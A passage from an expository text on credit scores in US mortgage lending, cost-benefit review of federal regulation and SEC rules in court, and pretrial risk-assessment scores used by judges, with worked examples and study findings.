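The growth of subprime lending gives mixed evidence on access to credit. Lenders used scores to approve people whom the older rules would have excluded, but they charged these borrowers more, and defaults on the loans rose sharply at the end of 2006. Poon notes that many borrowers who could have had prime loans also took subprime loans, in some disadvantaged areas perhaps because subprime lenders were easier to reach.

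People without a credit history have gained least from scores, which are calculated from that history. Freddie Mac encouraged underwriters to consider their rent and utility payments instead. Fannie Mae can buy a loan to someone with no score, but unless a waiver applies, it charges the same fee as for the lowest score band, even if the person has paid rent on time for twenty years.

For years, borrowers had no right to see their credit scores. Brokers began telling applicants that they had been rejected because of a weak FICO score, and consumer groups protested. In 2000, California's legislature gave consumers a right to know their scores, and Fair Isaac, hoping to avoid further regulation, began selling people their own scores online. Disputes over credit scores have since reached the European Union's highest court.

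### Admitting a second score

By then the whole market depended on one company's product. In 2018 Congress passed the Credit Score Competition Act as part of a larger banking law. It required the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, to create a process for approving other scoring models. Congress wanted more suppliers of scores but did not change the practice of requiring scores.

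In October 2022 the agency approved two models: FICO 10T, a newer FICO model, and VantageScore 4.0, from a company owned by the three credit bureaus. Both can use rent payments and changes in a person's debts over time. FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026) describes them as better at predicting default than Classic FICO. At that point the agency planned to require both new scores on every loan, where available, so the first attempt at reform would have required two scores instead of one.

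FHFA (2022) warned that the change would take time. The agency first aimed for early 2024, then moved the date to late 2025 after objections from the industry and members of Congress, according to HousingWire's *2025 Housing Market Forecast*. In January 2025 it withdrew the date. That July it suspended the plan to require two scores and said lenders could choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0. A pilot with 50 lenders began on 1 May 2026, and on 9 September Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac opened VantageScore to all their approved lenders.

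Much of the delay came from other rules and systems that depended on Classic FICO. Mortgage insurers must hold assets in proportion to their risk, and the formula used FICO scores. Fannie Mae's *Private Mortgage Insurer Eligibility Requirements Guidance 2026-01* (2026) supplied the new factors this rule needed from 30 September. Fannie Mae (2026) also had to rework the data it publishes for investors who take on some of its credit risk. Investors had years of experience with Classic FICO but none with its replacements, so Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released VantageScores for tens of millions of past loans. Even so, in June 2026, Sinnock's *Securitized market stepping up preparations for new scores* (2026) described firms still preparing comparisons with Classic FICO or adopting interim rating policies until they had more data.

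The regulator could order the two largest buyers to switch, but that alone could not end this lock-in, because each connected rule, program and dataset also had to change.

Fees were another obstacle. In May, *Questions Remain on VantageScore 4.0 Implementation* (Hollier, 2026) predicted that lenders and investors would stay cautious until they knew more about the fees. The September fee tables treated a VantageScore as equivalent to a FICO score 20 points lower, so a VantageScore of 708 cost the same as a FICO score of 688. *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that on 30 September the companies removed this difference by publishing new fees that use the existing Classic FICO table for both scores.

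An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, gave the example of borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. On the $300,000 loan in the table, the fee is $6,750 with the FICO score and $4,125 with the VantageScore. In September, with the 20-point reduction, the VantageScore fee would have been $5,250.

But a loan originator quoted in *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Liezel Once, 2026) said that people with long credit records, including herself, can score lower on VantageScore. Lenders may choose the model for each loan, as long as they use the same one for every borrower on it. A lender with both scores therefore has an incentive to submit the higher one, and Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac would then collect a smaller fee for taking on the same borrower.

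Lenders adopted VantageScore quickly once the fees matched. *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026) cites company figures showing that VantageScore's share of newly securitised mortgages rose from 5% in September to more than 20% in October. The company had earlier reported a share of more than 9% for May to August, which is hard to reconcile with the 5% for September. Fannie Mae's data lend some support to the October figure, since 37% of the conventional applications that lenders created in Desktop Underwriter in September included a VantageScore.

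On 24 November 2026 the FHFA announced that FICO 10T would follow, with a pilot in December 2027 and general use in September 2028. Classic FICO is to retire at that point, according to *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* (Baynes, 2026). The agency cautioned that these dates are targets.

FICO has therefore proved replaceable, though it took eight years from the 2018 law to open the market to a rival. The three credit bureaus have kept a stronger position, because they supply the records behind both FICO and VantageScore, and a lender that chooses VantageScore must request it from all three. The FHFA is still considering whether to accept reports from only two. The scoring requirement has loosened somewhat, and loans that go through Desktop Underwriter have no fixed minimum score. But a lender selling loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac must still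 deliver a score from an approved model whenever the borrower has one.

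## Presidents and courts extend cost-benefit analysis to regulation, 1981 to 2025

Cost-benefit analysis had already given the White House grounds to refuse dams when President Reagan applied it to federal regulation. Under Executive Order 12291 of 17 February 1981 (Reagan Library text), agencies were not to regulate "unless the potential benefits to society from the regulation outweigh the potential costs". Among approaches that would achieve the same aim, they had to choose the one with the lowest net cost to society. They also had to write a regulatory impact analysis for each major rule and send it to the Office of Management and Budget, the successor to the Bureau of the Budget.

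The government pays for a dam, but companies pay most of the cost of a workplace or pollution rule, so the order looked to many people like a favour to business. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Reagan Orders Cost-Benefit Analysis of Regulations* (1981) called it the most significant step yet in the administration's campaign to relieve the private sector of regulation. A commentary from the same year in the Cato Institute's archive pointed out that the order required agencies to demonstrate that benefits exceeded costs, but did not explain how to do this when many of the effects had no numerical value.

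Liberals thought this gap would favour industry. According to the Rutgers Bloustein School's *The Peak of Trump’s Fact-Free Vendetta Against Regulation* (2025), a republished opinion article, they argued that a rule's benefits are spread across the whole public and harder to count than the costs to a few companies. They also complained that agencies took their cost estimates from the affected industries, which exaggerated the costs.

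### Clinton's order and White House review

President Clinton revoked Reagan's order in September 1993 but kept a softer form of its test. His replacement, *Executive Order #12866*, requires only that benefits "justify" costs. It also requires agencies to consider effects that are hard to quantify, as well as fairness and who gains or loses.

The order also sets out how the White House reviews rules. An agency sends each significant draft, with an assessment of its costs and benefits, to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget. If the rule is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, the agency must also quantify its effects where feasible and compare the rule with alternatives. OIRA normally has 90 days to review the draft, and the agency may not publish the rule until OIRA finishes or the time runs out. If OIRA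 sends a draft back, it must explain why in writing. The president or vice president settles any dispute that remains. After publication, the agency must identify the changes OIRA suggested.

Clinton's order did not apply to independent agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets. It also gave no one the right to enforce it in court. OIRA could delay a rule that lacked an estimate, but a company could not have the rule struck down merely because the agency had breached the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* describes cost-benefit analysis as one of several inputs to a decision, alongside the governing statute and the administration's priorities.

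### Why both parties kept the test

In the 1994 election campaign, Republicans promised to go further and write the cost-benefit test into statute, and the House passed a bill the next year. The bill failed in the Senate, largely because Clinton had already reaffirmed the requirement, according to the Rutgers Bloustein School article. The article argues that by then policy experts of all political leanings found the method too respectable to discard. Review by OIRA also let every president examine and delay an agency's rule before the public saw it.

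As economists became better at valuing health, the test's opponents gained another reason to keep it. Health agencies can use these values to state their benefits in the same unit as industry's costs, and the benefits are often very large. A common method starts from wages. Suppose workers accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that raises their yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand such workers would together receive an extra $10 million a year, and about one would die each year because of the added risk. By this reasoning, preventing one death is worth $10 million, and a pollution rule that prevents 500 deaths a year has annual benefits of $5 billion. One objection to this method is that poor workers may accept a risk for less because they need the job.

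President Obama reaffirmed Clinton's principles in a January 2011 order (Federal Register, 2011). Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under Obama, widened the analysis to include benefits to people outside the United States and a cost of $21.40 per metric ton of carbon released. At that price, a rule that prevented ten million tons of emissions would add $214 million to its benefits. Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA analyst quoted in the Rutgers Bloustein School article, says people began to see the method as supporting stricter regulation.

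Each side could now expect the test to help it in some disputes, so neither had a strong reason to abolish it. The change was less helpful for rules whose benefits were still hard to value in dollars, including many SEC rules.

### The SEC loses its proxy access rule

The SEC evaluated the costs and benefits of its proposals for decades without being ordered to, according to Ahdieh's *Re-Analyzing Cost-Benefit Analysis*. In 1996 Congress told it to consider whether a rule would promote "efficiency, competition, and capital formation", in addition to protecting investors. Courts at first showed little interest in questioning the agency's assessments. Kraus and Raso's *Rational Boundaries for SEC Cost-Benefit Analysis* says that in hindsight the SEC seems to have volunteered for a "suicide mission". It also finds that, before Congress passed the statutes that challengers now rely on, judges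 had begun to move towards requiring an assessment of economic effects.

In 2005 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, faulted the SEC for not estimating certain costs. The SEC had said that it had no reliable basis for an estimate, but the court thought that it could at least have given a range. Six years later, in *Business Roundtable v. SEC*, the court struck down the SEC's "proxy access rule", which would have let some shareholders put their own board candidates in the voting materials that a company sends out. According to Justia's *Business Roundtable, et al. v. SEC*, the court found that the SEC had framed costs and benefits inconsistently, contradicted itself, left serious objections unanswered, and neither quantified certain costs nor explained why it could not. The court also complained that some of the agency's assessments "had no basis beyond mere speculation",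 as quoted by Cox and Baucom (2012), whose slides criticise the decision as a "usurpation" of the SEC's authority.

The 1996 act does not use the phrase "cost-benefit analysis" or require numbers. After *Business Roundtable*, however, an SEC lawyer had good reason to fear that a court might strike down a whole rule over a missing number. In terms of the four stages, judicial review had made the analysis a requirement in practice, although the written duty was only to "consider" certain effects.

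### Michigan v. EPA

The Supreme Court considered a different omission in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate toxic emissions from power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The EPA decided that cost was irrelevant to that finding and that it would consider cost later, when it set emission limits.

The agency had prepared an analysis for White House review. It estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year and the measurable benefits of cutting the toxic pollutants at $4 million to $6 million. The same equipment would also remove fine particles, which cause early deaths, and counting that benefit brought the total to between $37 billion and $90 billion.

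Five of the nine justices ruled that the EPA had to consider cost before deciding to regulate at all. They would not uphold the decision based on an analysis that the agency had chosen not to rely on. They did not require a formal analysis that put a dollar value on every effect, and they left open whether the EPA could count the side benefits. The four dissenters thought it was enough that the agency had weighed costs when it set the limits. A lower court left the rule in force despite the omission, and the EPA issued a separate finding on cost in 2016.

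### Thirty days to repair the buyback rule

A court struck down a later SEC rule on buybacks, in which a company purchases its own shares. Managers may do this because they think the shares are cheap, but also because having fewer shares raises earnings per share, which can trigger a bonus. In February 2022 the SEC published a proposal to make companies report each day's buybacks within one business day and disclose their reasons. The agency said it could not quantify many of the economic effects, so it described them in words and asked the public for data that would help.

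The US Chamber of Commerce (a business lobby) and two other groups suggested three analyses the SEC could do. It could use academic databases on executive pay to measure how closely bonus plans based on earnings per share were correlated with buybacks. It could repeat a British study with American companies' existing filings to count the managers who had earned a bonus only because of a buyback. It could also compare share prices and trading in countries with different disclosure rules.

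The SEC adopted a milder rule in May 2023, with daily figures due only once a quarter, but still maintained that many effects could not be quantified. The business groups sued nine days later. On 31 October, in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. SEC* (2023), the Fifth Circuit rejected their broadest argument about quantification. It held that the SEC has no general duty to quantify, because the statutes require it only to "consider" economic effects and a qualitative analysis can do that.

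But the SEC's only stated reason for relying on words was that numbers were unavailable. It admitted that it had never considered the three suggestions, and its lawyers first addressed them at oral argument, which was too late. The court accepted that an agency need not create data that do not exist, but the SEC had asked for data and then ignored what it received.

The judges also found that the SEC had not proven the rule's benefits. The SEC had not shown that improperly motivated buybacks were a genuine problem, so the judges saw no rational basis for the investor uncertainty that the rule was meant to reduce. The SEC also argued that disclosure would make share prices more accurate, because companies currently keep quiet for fear of giving valuable information to competitors. This contradicted its reasoning about costs, which was that the disclosures would reveal little of value.

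The Fifth Circuit saw a serious possibility that the SEC could fix these defects and gave it 30 days to do so. On 22 November the SEC asked for an indefinite extension, and the court refused four days later. On 1 December the agency wrote that it had not been able to correct the defects in time. The court vacated (cancelled) the rule on 19 December.

The deadline mattered as well as the missing numbers. The SEC had taken more than fourteen months to turn the published proposal into a final rule, and it now had one month to answer suggestions that included two comparative studies. The court had not found that the rule would do more harm than good, and earlier in the judgment it had accepted the SEC's evidence as sufficient for the rule to survive a free-speech challenge.

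The ruling leaves agencies free to use words instead of numbers, but makes this risky. If an opponent can describe a plausible way to produce a number, the agency has to try it or explain why it won't work, even though no statute specifically requires the calculation.

### Two related rules at one meeting

In August 2025 a different panel of the Fifth Circuit sent back two more SEC rules in *National Association of Private Fund Managers v. SEC* (2025). One required reports on short sales, in which an investor sells borrowed shares hoping to buy them back for less. The other covered the lending of such shares. The SEC had adopted both at the same meeting on 13 October 2023, about 75 minutes apart.

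The SEC measures each rule against a baseline, its best estimate of the world without that rule. The baseline includes rules the agency has already adopted but usually leaves out those it has only proposed. The analysis of the short-sale rule therefore counted the lending rule, which the commissioners had just approved, but the analysis of the lending rule did not count the short-sale rule. The SEC argued that including the overlap in both analyses would be double-counting. The judges called its approach a "short-cutting fiction". The two rules bound different firms, so each rule might affect the other differently, and the agency had plainly intended to adopt both.

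The panel ordered the SEC to "consider and quantify" the rules' combined impact. It did not explain how this fitted with the 2023 holding that the same statutory wording creates no general duty to quantify, but it stressed that its ruling applied only to closely related rules adopted together. The SEC's lawyers had argued that the agency discussed the economic effects thoroughly and "reasonably balanced competing concerns" (Mekelburg, 2025, *Hedge Funds Win Review of SEC's Short Sale Disclosure Rule*).

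This time the judges left the rules in place while the SEC redid the analysis, but the ruling has still led to a long delay. The National Law Review's *SEC Again Extends Short Sale and Securities Lending Rules' Compliance Deadlines* (2025) reports that firms now have until January 2028 to comply with the short-sale rule, three years after the original date, and until September 2028 for the lending rule. Congress had called in 2010 for public disclosure of short sales.

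By the time of that judgment, the SEC had also lost its exemption from White House review. President Trump's Order 14215, published in the Federal Register (2025) in February, required independent agencies to submit their significant rules to OIRA, with an exception for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. The order presents the requirement mainly as a matter of presidential control over agencies, and the same administration later exempted some deregulation from analysis. OIRA now reviews the SEC's significant rules before the agency publishes them, and a court can review them afterwards if someone sues. Ballotpedia's *SEC moves to rescind 2024 climate disclosure rule* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the SEC sent OIRA a proposal to withdraw its rule on climate risk.

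### When the statute has already made the choice

Courts do not always read a duty to compare costs and benefits into a statute. The Supreme Court declined to do so in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan*, decided in June 1981, four months after Reagan's order. The case concerned limits on cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease in textile workers. The statute required the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to protect workers' health "to the extent feasible". Textile companies argued that the agency also had to show a reasonable relationship between the limits' costs and benefits.

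The majority disagreed. They read "feasible" as "capable of being done" and held that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits by putting workers' health first, unless protecting it was unachievable. They wrote that when Congress wanted cost-benefit analysis, it made this clear in the statute. One of their examples was the Flood Control Act of 1936, which set the test the Corps had to meet.

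*Donovan* and *Michigan* are compatible because "feasible" gives an agency less freedom in what it weighs than "appropriate" does. What an agency may weigh therefore depends on the wording of its statute, which a president cannot change by order. OSHA must still send OIRA an assessment of costs and benefits for a major health standard, but it may not weaken the standard merely because the costs exceed the benefits. The SEC's duty to "consider" economic effects is less definite than either of those terms, which helps explain why courts have disagreed about how much analysis it requires.

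### Can anyone put numbers on financial rules?

The campaign group Better Markets, which favours strict financial regulation, argues that courts have asked the SEC to do the impossible. Hall (2025), in *The Trump Administration Seeks to Paralyze Agencies*, lists benefits that cannot be measured, such as the frauds a rule deters and investors' confidence in honest markets. Financial firms hold much of the relevant data and share it selectively. They can also give a precise figure for their compliance costs, even if it is exaggerated, while the agency can only describe the benefits. Hall adds that regulators weaken rules just to make lawsuits less likely to succeed.

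The benefit of a rule meant to prevent financial crises is hard to estimate. Hall puts the eventual cost of the 2008 crisis at more than $20 trillion. Suppose a rule costs $5 billion a year and slightly lowers the yearly probability of a crisis that size. If the reduction is 0.1 percentage points, the expected benefit is $20 billion a year and the rule easily passes. If it is 0.01 points, the benefit is $2 billion and the rule fails. Crises on this scale are too rare for an analyst to determine from past data which figure is right, so an official who wants a particular answer can choose the assumption that gives it.

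The calculation is still somewhat useful. The rule breaks even if it reduces the yearly probability by 0.025 percentage points. Critics and supporters can then debate whether that reduction is plausible, which is easier to examine than a general claim that the rule makes markets safer. The agency would also have a reasoned answer to the complaint that it had not tried to quantify anything.

Hall also objects that agencies analyse rules one at a time and so miss how the rules work together to prevent a crisis. In the 2025 judgment, the court asked for a joint analysis of two rules, though at the request of investment funds that wanted both struck down. A joint analysis could reveal shared benefits as well as shared costs.

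Defenders of strict review can reply that the SEC lost its recent cases more because it was careless than because economics has limits. The agency had treated the same disclosures as valuable in one passage and nearly worthless in another, a contradiction that could be noticed without a model of the next crisis. In 2005 the court had asked the agency only to estimate a range. Judicial review also protects existing regulation from careless repeal. The standard the Fifth Circuit applied comes from a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's withdrawal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars.

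The reply is strongest for contradictions and ignored evidence, which any competent agency should be able to avoid, and weaker for the remedy. A court can send a faulty analysis back and leave the rule in force, as it did with the power-plant rule, or cancel the rule after a month, as it did with the buyback rule. Both remedies require the agency to do better work, but cancelling the rule also removes whatever protection it would have given investors, before anyone has established whether that protection was worth the cost.

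## Judges are told to consult risk scores, 2011 to 2024

Judges deciding whether to jail someone before trial often receive a ready-made analysis in the form of a score, whereas the SEC has to write its own analyses. Such scores date back to 1928, when the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men on parole from Illinois prisons. He compared them on 21 facts, such as their work record and type of offence, and gave each man a point for every fact associated with fewer parole violations than average. Of the men with 16 or more points, 1.5% broke parole, compared with 76% of those with four or fewer. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Burgess tested his table on the same men he had used to build it. Even so, Illinois was using similar tables within a few years.

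### Scoring one defendant

A modern risk assessment instrument can be almost as simple. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed and gives away, has nine factors and a published point system. According to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which helps courts use the tool, the PSA's designers analysed about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide, and many counties in other states have adopted it too.

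Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting. He is awaiting trial on another charge, has one conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor crime) and missed one court hearing last year. He has never received a jail sentence. The table applies the points in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) to his case.

| Fact about the defendant | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
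| Aged 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| No previous jail sentence | – | 0 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No violence flag |

If the man were 23, his score for a new arrest would fall from 5 to 4. If prosecutors had dropped the older charge before this arrest, it would fall to 3. If the new charge were assault instead of shoplifting, he would get two more points, enough to trigger the violence flag.

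Local officials write a separate matrix that turns the scores into recommendations for the judge. The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled on automatic recommendations in *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018). One defendant in the case, Hassan Travis, was charged with robbing a man in Newark and shooting at him. Travis had no convictions and the lowest possible score on both scales, but the robbery charge produced a recommendation against release. The trial judge detained him, citing the recommendation, the violence of the offence and other reasons.

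### What the laws require

Kentucky, New Jersey and the federal prison system all require officials to use a score, but give them different amounts of freedom to depart from it.

| Law | Must officials use the score? | Must they follow it? | Must they explain a departure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 2011 | Yes | No | Yes, but a few spoken words are enough |
| New Jersey, in force from 2017 | Yes | No | Yes, in writing |
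| First Step Act, 2018 | Yes | Mostly | A warden must make specific findings |

Kentucky has assessed defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Legislators changed the role of these assessments in 2011, after the number of people behind bars had grown for a decade. Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011) orders courts to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money up front, and to consider extra conditions, such as drug tests, for those at moderate risk. Courts keep discretion because they decide how much risk a defendant poses. The section did not mention the assessment until July 2012, when an amendment added that the court "shall consider" it, according to the history printed with Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options of verified and eligible defendant*.

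New Jersey law, as published by the state Legislature, requires judges to consider both the risk assessment and the recommendation before making any release decision. They have 48 hours from the defendant's arrival in jail to decide. They must also give the written explanation that the *Baker* judge left out. This duty is stricter than Kentucky's because a higher court can examine the explanation later. In another case published by New Jersey Courts, appeal judges criticised a trial court for not explaining why it had rejected a recommendation to detain. The trial court had given weight to the defendant's low scores, which did not take into account the several years he had spent in a juvenile facility.

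The First Step Act gives the score more direct force in federal prisons. It ordered a new risk assessment, as The Appeal noted, which prison staff must use to put each prisoner in one of four risk categories. Eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit for every thirty days they spend in approved programmes, or fifteen if they have stayed at minimum or low risk over two assessments. A prisoner who completes 360 days of programmes would therefore earn 120 days of credit at the lower rate and 180 at the higher. Normally only minimum- and low-risk prisoners may use the credits to move early to home confinement or supervised release. A warden can approve other prisoners only after finding that they would not endanger society, have tried in good faith to reduce their risk and are unlikely to reoffend.

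### Kentucky's judges return to their habits

The law professor Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky's 2011 law using data on more than a million criminal cases. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of defendants whom judges released without requiring bail money rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, and by more among those with low or moderate scores. But Stevenson said judges were soon "going back to their prior ways". By the start of 2016 more than half of the increase had disappeared, although the law still required judges to consider the score.

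Stevenson also found that the number of people leaving jail in Kentucky rose much less than expected from the change in bail decisions. Some defendants who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway. Missed hearings and arrests of released defendants also increased somewhat, whereas supporters of such tools had hoped for improvement without such drawbacks.

Many Kentucky judges kept requiring money bail. *Disparate Justice*, an undated report from the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, found that it still applied in nearly 60% of the state's cases. Meanwhile, the state's Supreme Court authorised a statewide programme of administrative release from January 2017, according to Adams Attorneys, a law firm. The programme covers people with low or moderate risk scores who are charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours. In those cases, the score can lead to release without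 a judge considering it first.

*Judging Risk* examined sentencing data from Virginia, whose risk assessment others had praised as a national model, and found that judges there also varied widely in how much they used it. In a survey in the same article, judges were divided about whether such scores belong in sentencing at all. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared Kentucky and Virginia and concluded that the effects of these tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

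### Recommendations as protection from blame

Kentucky's judges changed their decisions at first, and Albright (2025) asked why in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Before June 2011, pretrial officers could already tell judges a defendant's risk level by phone. The new law added a recommendation to require no money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. If the recommendation only informed judges about risk, it should have changed little, because the risk level already contained that information. But if it protected judges from blame when a released defendant committed a crime, they should have become more lenient.

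Albright expresses the second idea as a rule. Let D be the cost to a judge of being responsible for someone's detention, and M the blame if a defendant she released without money bail misses court or is arrested again. She requires money if

P(misconduct) > D × P(detention) / M.

Suppose that D is 2, M is 10 and half of the defendants who owe bail money stay in jail. The judge requires money whenever the probability of misconduct exceeds 10%. If the recommendation lets her share the blame with the legislature and M drops to 5, the threshold rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% risk now goes home without paying, even though nobody has learned anything new about him. This is the blame threshold from the opening section, but here the recommendation helps the defendant.

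Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, when Kentucky's method of calculating the scores did not change. Scores from 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Before the law, 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants avoided money bail. Afterwards, that share rose by about 15 percentage points. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation.

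The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which could explain part of the rise. Albright therefore looked at the boundary between 5 and 6 points, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. At that boundary, the low-risk label raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 9.9 percentage points after the law. This was only about 2 percentage points more than before, which suggests that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases.

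The recommendation applies to defendants with 13 points but not to those with 14. The difference in lenient decisions at this boundary grew from 6.5 to 12.7 percentage points after the law. Part of this 6.2-point increase comes from the wider use of labels, and removing it leaves roughly 4.6 points. Only 16% of defendants just above the boundary avoided money bail, so the recommendation by itself made lenient decisions 30–40% more likely in borderline cases. Lenient decisions also increased by about 15 points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom judges could easily see were low risk without a label.

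Albright's evidence that recommendations affect judges is strong, though the data cover less than three months before the law took effect. The evidence about blame is weaker, because court records contain judges' decisions but not their motives. Kentucky's recommendation came from the legislature, so some judges may have followed it out of respect for a new law. Albright relies partly on anecdotes as evidence of motive. For instance, judges in New York City said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, after a person released on low bail killed someone, a district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment.

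Records from other agencies also suggest that recommendations affect decisions. Albright cites a 2024 study by Hausman, which found that US immigration authorities released half as many people after their software stopped recommending release, although the software's risk predictions changed at the same time. An older study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl used officials' arithmetic mistakes in applying sentencing guidelines as a natural experiment, and found that judges' sentences tended to move in the same direction as the error.

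In Kentucky, the cut-off for recommending release without money bail mattered as much as the scores. Legislators set it at 14 points, which covered the about 90% of defendants with low or moderate scores. Before the law, judges had let only 32% of all defendants avoid money bail, and a cut-off matching that practice would have been 4 points. Legislators were therefore asking judges to be much more lenient. Judges did become more lenient, but they still required money from more than half of low- and moderate-risk defendants.

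### Do overrides improve decisions?

A judge who overrides a recommendation may have noticed something the tool missed, or may be making a mistake. It is hard to tell which, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. The tools lack the same information. According to Stanford Law School (2019), the cases used to build the PSA came only from defendants who had been released at some point before trial.

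In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed a method that compares judges in the same court, who receive similar mixes of cases but release different shares of defendants. The more lenient judges' results help estimate what would have happened to people whom stricter judges detained, had they been released. The data came from one American city and began in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

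When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Most judges chose no better than at random. Suppose the algorithm recommends detaining 100 people and a judge releases 20 of them. If she has useful information, those 20 should cause less trouble than the other 80 would have. If they cause just as much, she could have picked them at random with the same result.

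This is a good argument for making overrides harder, but a general rule would also restrain the judges whose overrides help. A court could instead show judges how their past overrides turned out, without restricting the skilled ones. Angelova and colleagues published the journal version in 2025.

Public scrutiny does not seem to make judges choose better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, by the same researchers, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct before trial hardly changed. This fits the idea that judges use recommendations to protect themselves, but judges who want to look tough before an election might detain more high-risk people even without an algorithm.

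### The Dane County trial

Researchers in all these studies had to work around the lack of random assignment. A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, came close to assigning scores at random from 2017. Staff calculated a PSA for every eligible person arrested but showed the result and its recommendation to the judge in only about half of the cases. Kosuke Imai and colleagues published early results in 2023, based on almost 1,900 first arrests. The PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the defendants did afterwards. It may have led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores, but these findings were much less certain.

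Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues later analyzed the trial and found, in a paper published in 2025, that the recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with either the PSA or a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, would have made the decisions worse.

The Dane County trial's results may differ from those of Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that the algorithm beat most judges, because the two courts had different judges, defendants and rules for turning scores into recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang also evaluated overrides in particular, while the Dane County researchers evaluated all bail decisions. In Dane County, the tool may have agreed with the judge in most cases and added little in the rest. A judge who regularly sees scores may also learn to guess them when they are missing, which would make the effect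 look smaller.

The trial does show that a court can introduce a score without changing much. Elsewhere, judges use scores selectively. The Verge's *Judges are using algorithms to justify doing what they already want* reports that Sino Esthappan, a Northwestern University researcher who interviewed judges extensively, found some who used scores to justify what they already wanted to do. Official records would then show a judge following the tool, even though it had no influence on the result. A legislature can require judges to consult a score, but it cannot tell from compliance alone whether they rely on it.

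### Consistency and its limits

The strongest argument for these tools is that judges without them are inconsistent and often wrong. Albright cites an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) that courts could cut the number of people in jail by 42% with no increase in crime if an algorithm made bail decisions. The algorithm would release low-risk people whom judges detain, and detain some high-risk people whom judges release. But the estimate assumes that nobody overrides the algorithm, a condition no court has accepted.

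The number of people who spent ten or more days in jail in New Jersey fell by a third after the state's pretrial reform, according to Law360's *NJ Bail Reform Sees Strides Despite Growing Pains*, which summarised *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Anderson, Redcross and colleagues, 2019). Their employer, the research organisation MDRC, attributes the improvement to a package of changes that included nearly eliminating money bail (*Study Finds New Jersey’s Pretrial Reform Shows Early Signs*). The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) score may have helped politically, since legislators could abolish money bail more easily if judges had another way to identify dangerous defendants. Mecklenburg County in North Carolina also used less money bail after it adopted the PSA and related policies, according to Arnold Ventures, which funded the New Jersey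 study.

Another advantage of a published point table is that a defendant can check it. Jonathan Mercedes, whose case the New Jersey Supreme Court decided together with Travis's, received two assessments, one for a shooting and one for drug offences. The first gave him 4 out of 6 for both missing court and new crime. The second used the same history but counted the shooting as a pending charge, which raised the scores to 5 and 6. The trial judge decided that the shooting charges did not meet the definition of "pending", and the Supreme Court agreed. The judge could correct the error because the factor was visible.

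Such corrections cannot fix a record that is accurate but reflects unequal policing. Suppose two young men smoke marijuana equally often where it is illegal, and police patrol only one man's street. That man is more likely to have a conviction or a pending charge, both of which raise his score. Testing the PSA on past cases may not reveal the problem, because it predicts arrests, and police are also more likely to arrest him again. APPR reports that the PSA predicts well across all racial and ethnic groups, but it can still overstate how often members of one group commit crimes. NACDL's *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments* reports that defence lawyers have raised this concern and also fear that scores may lead to more detention.

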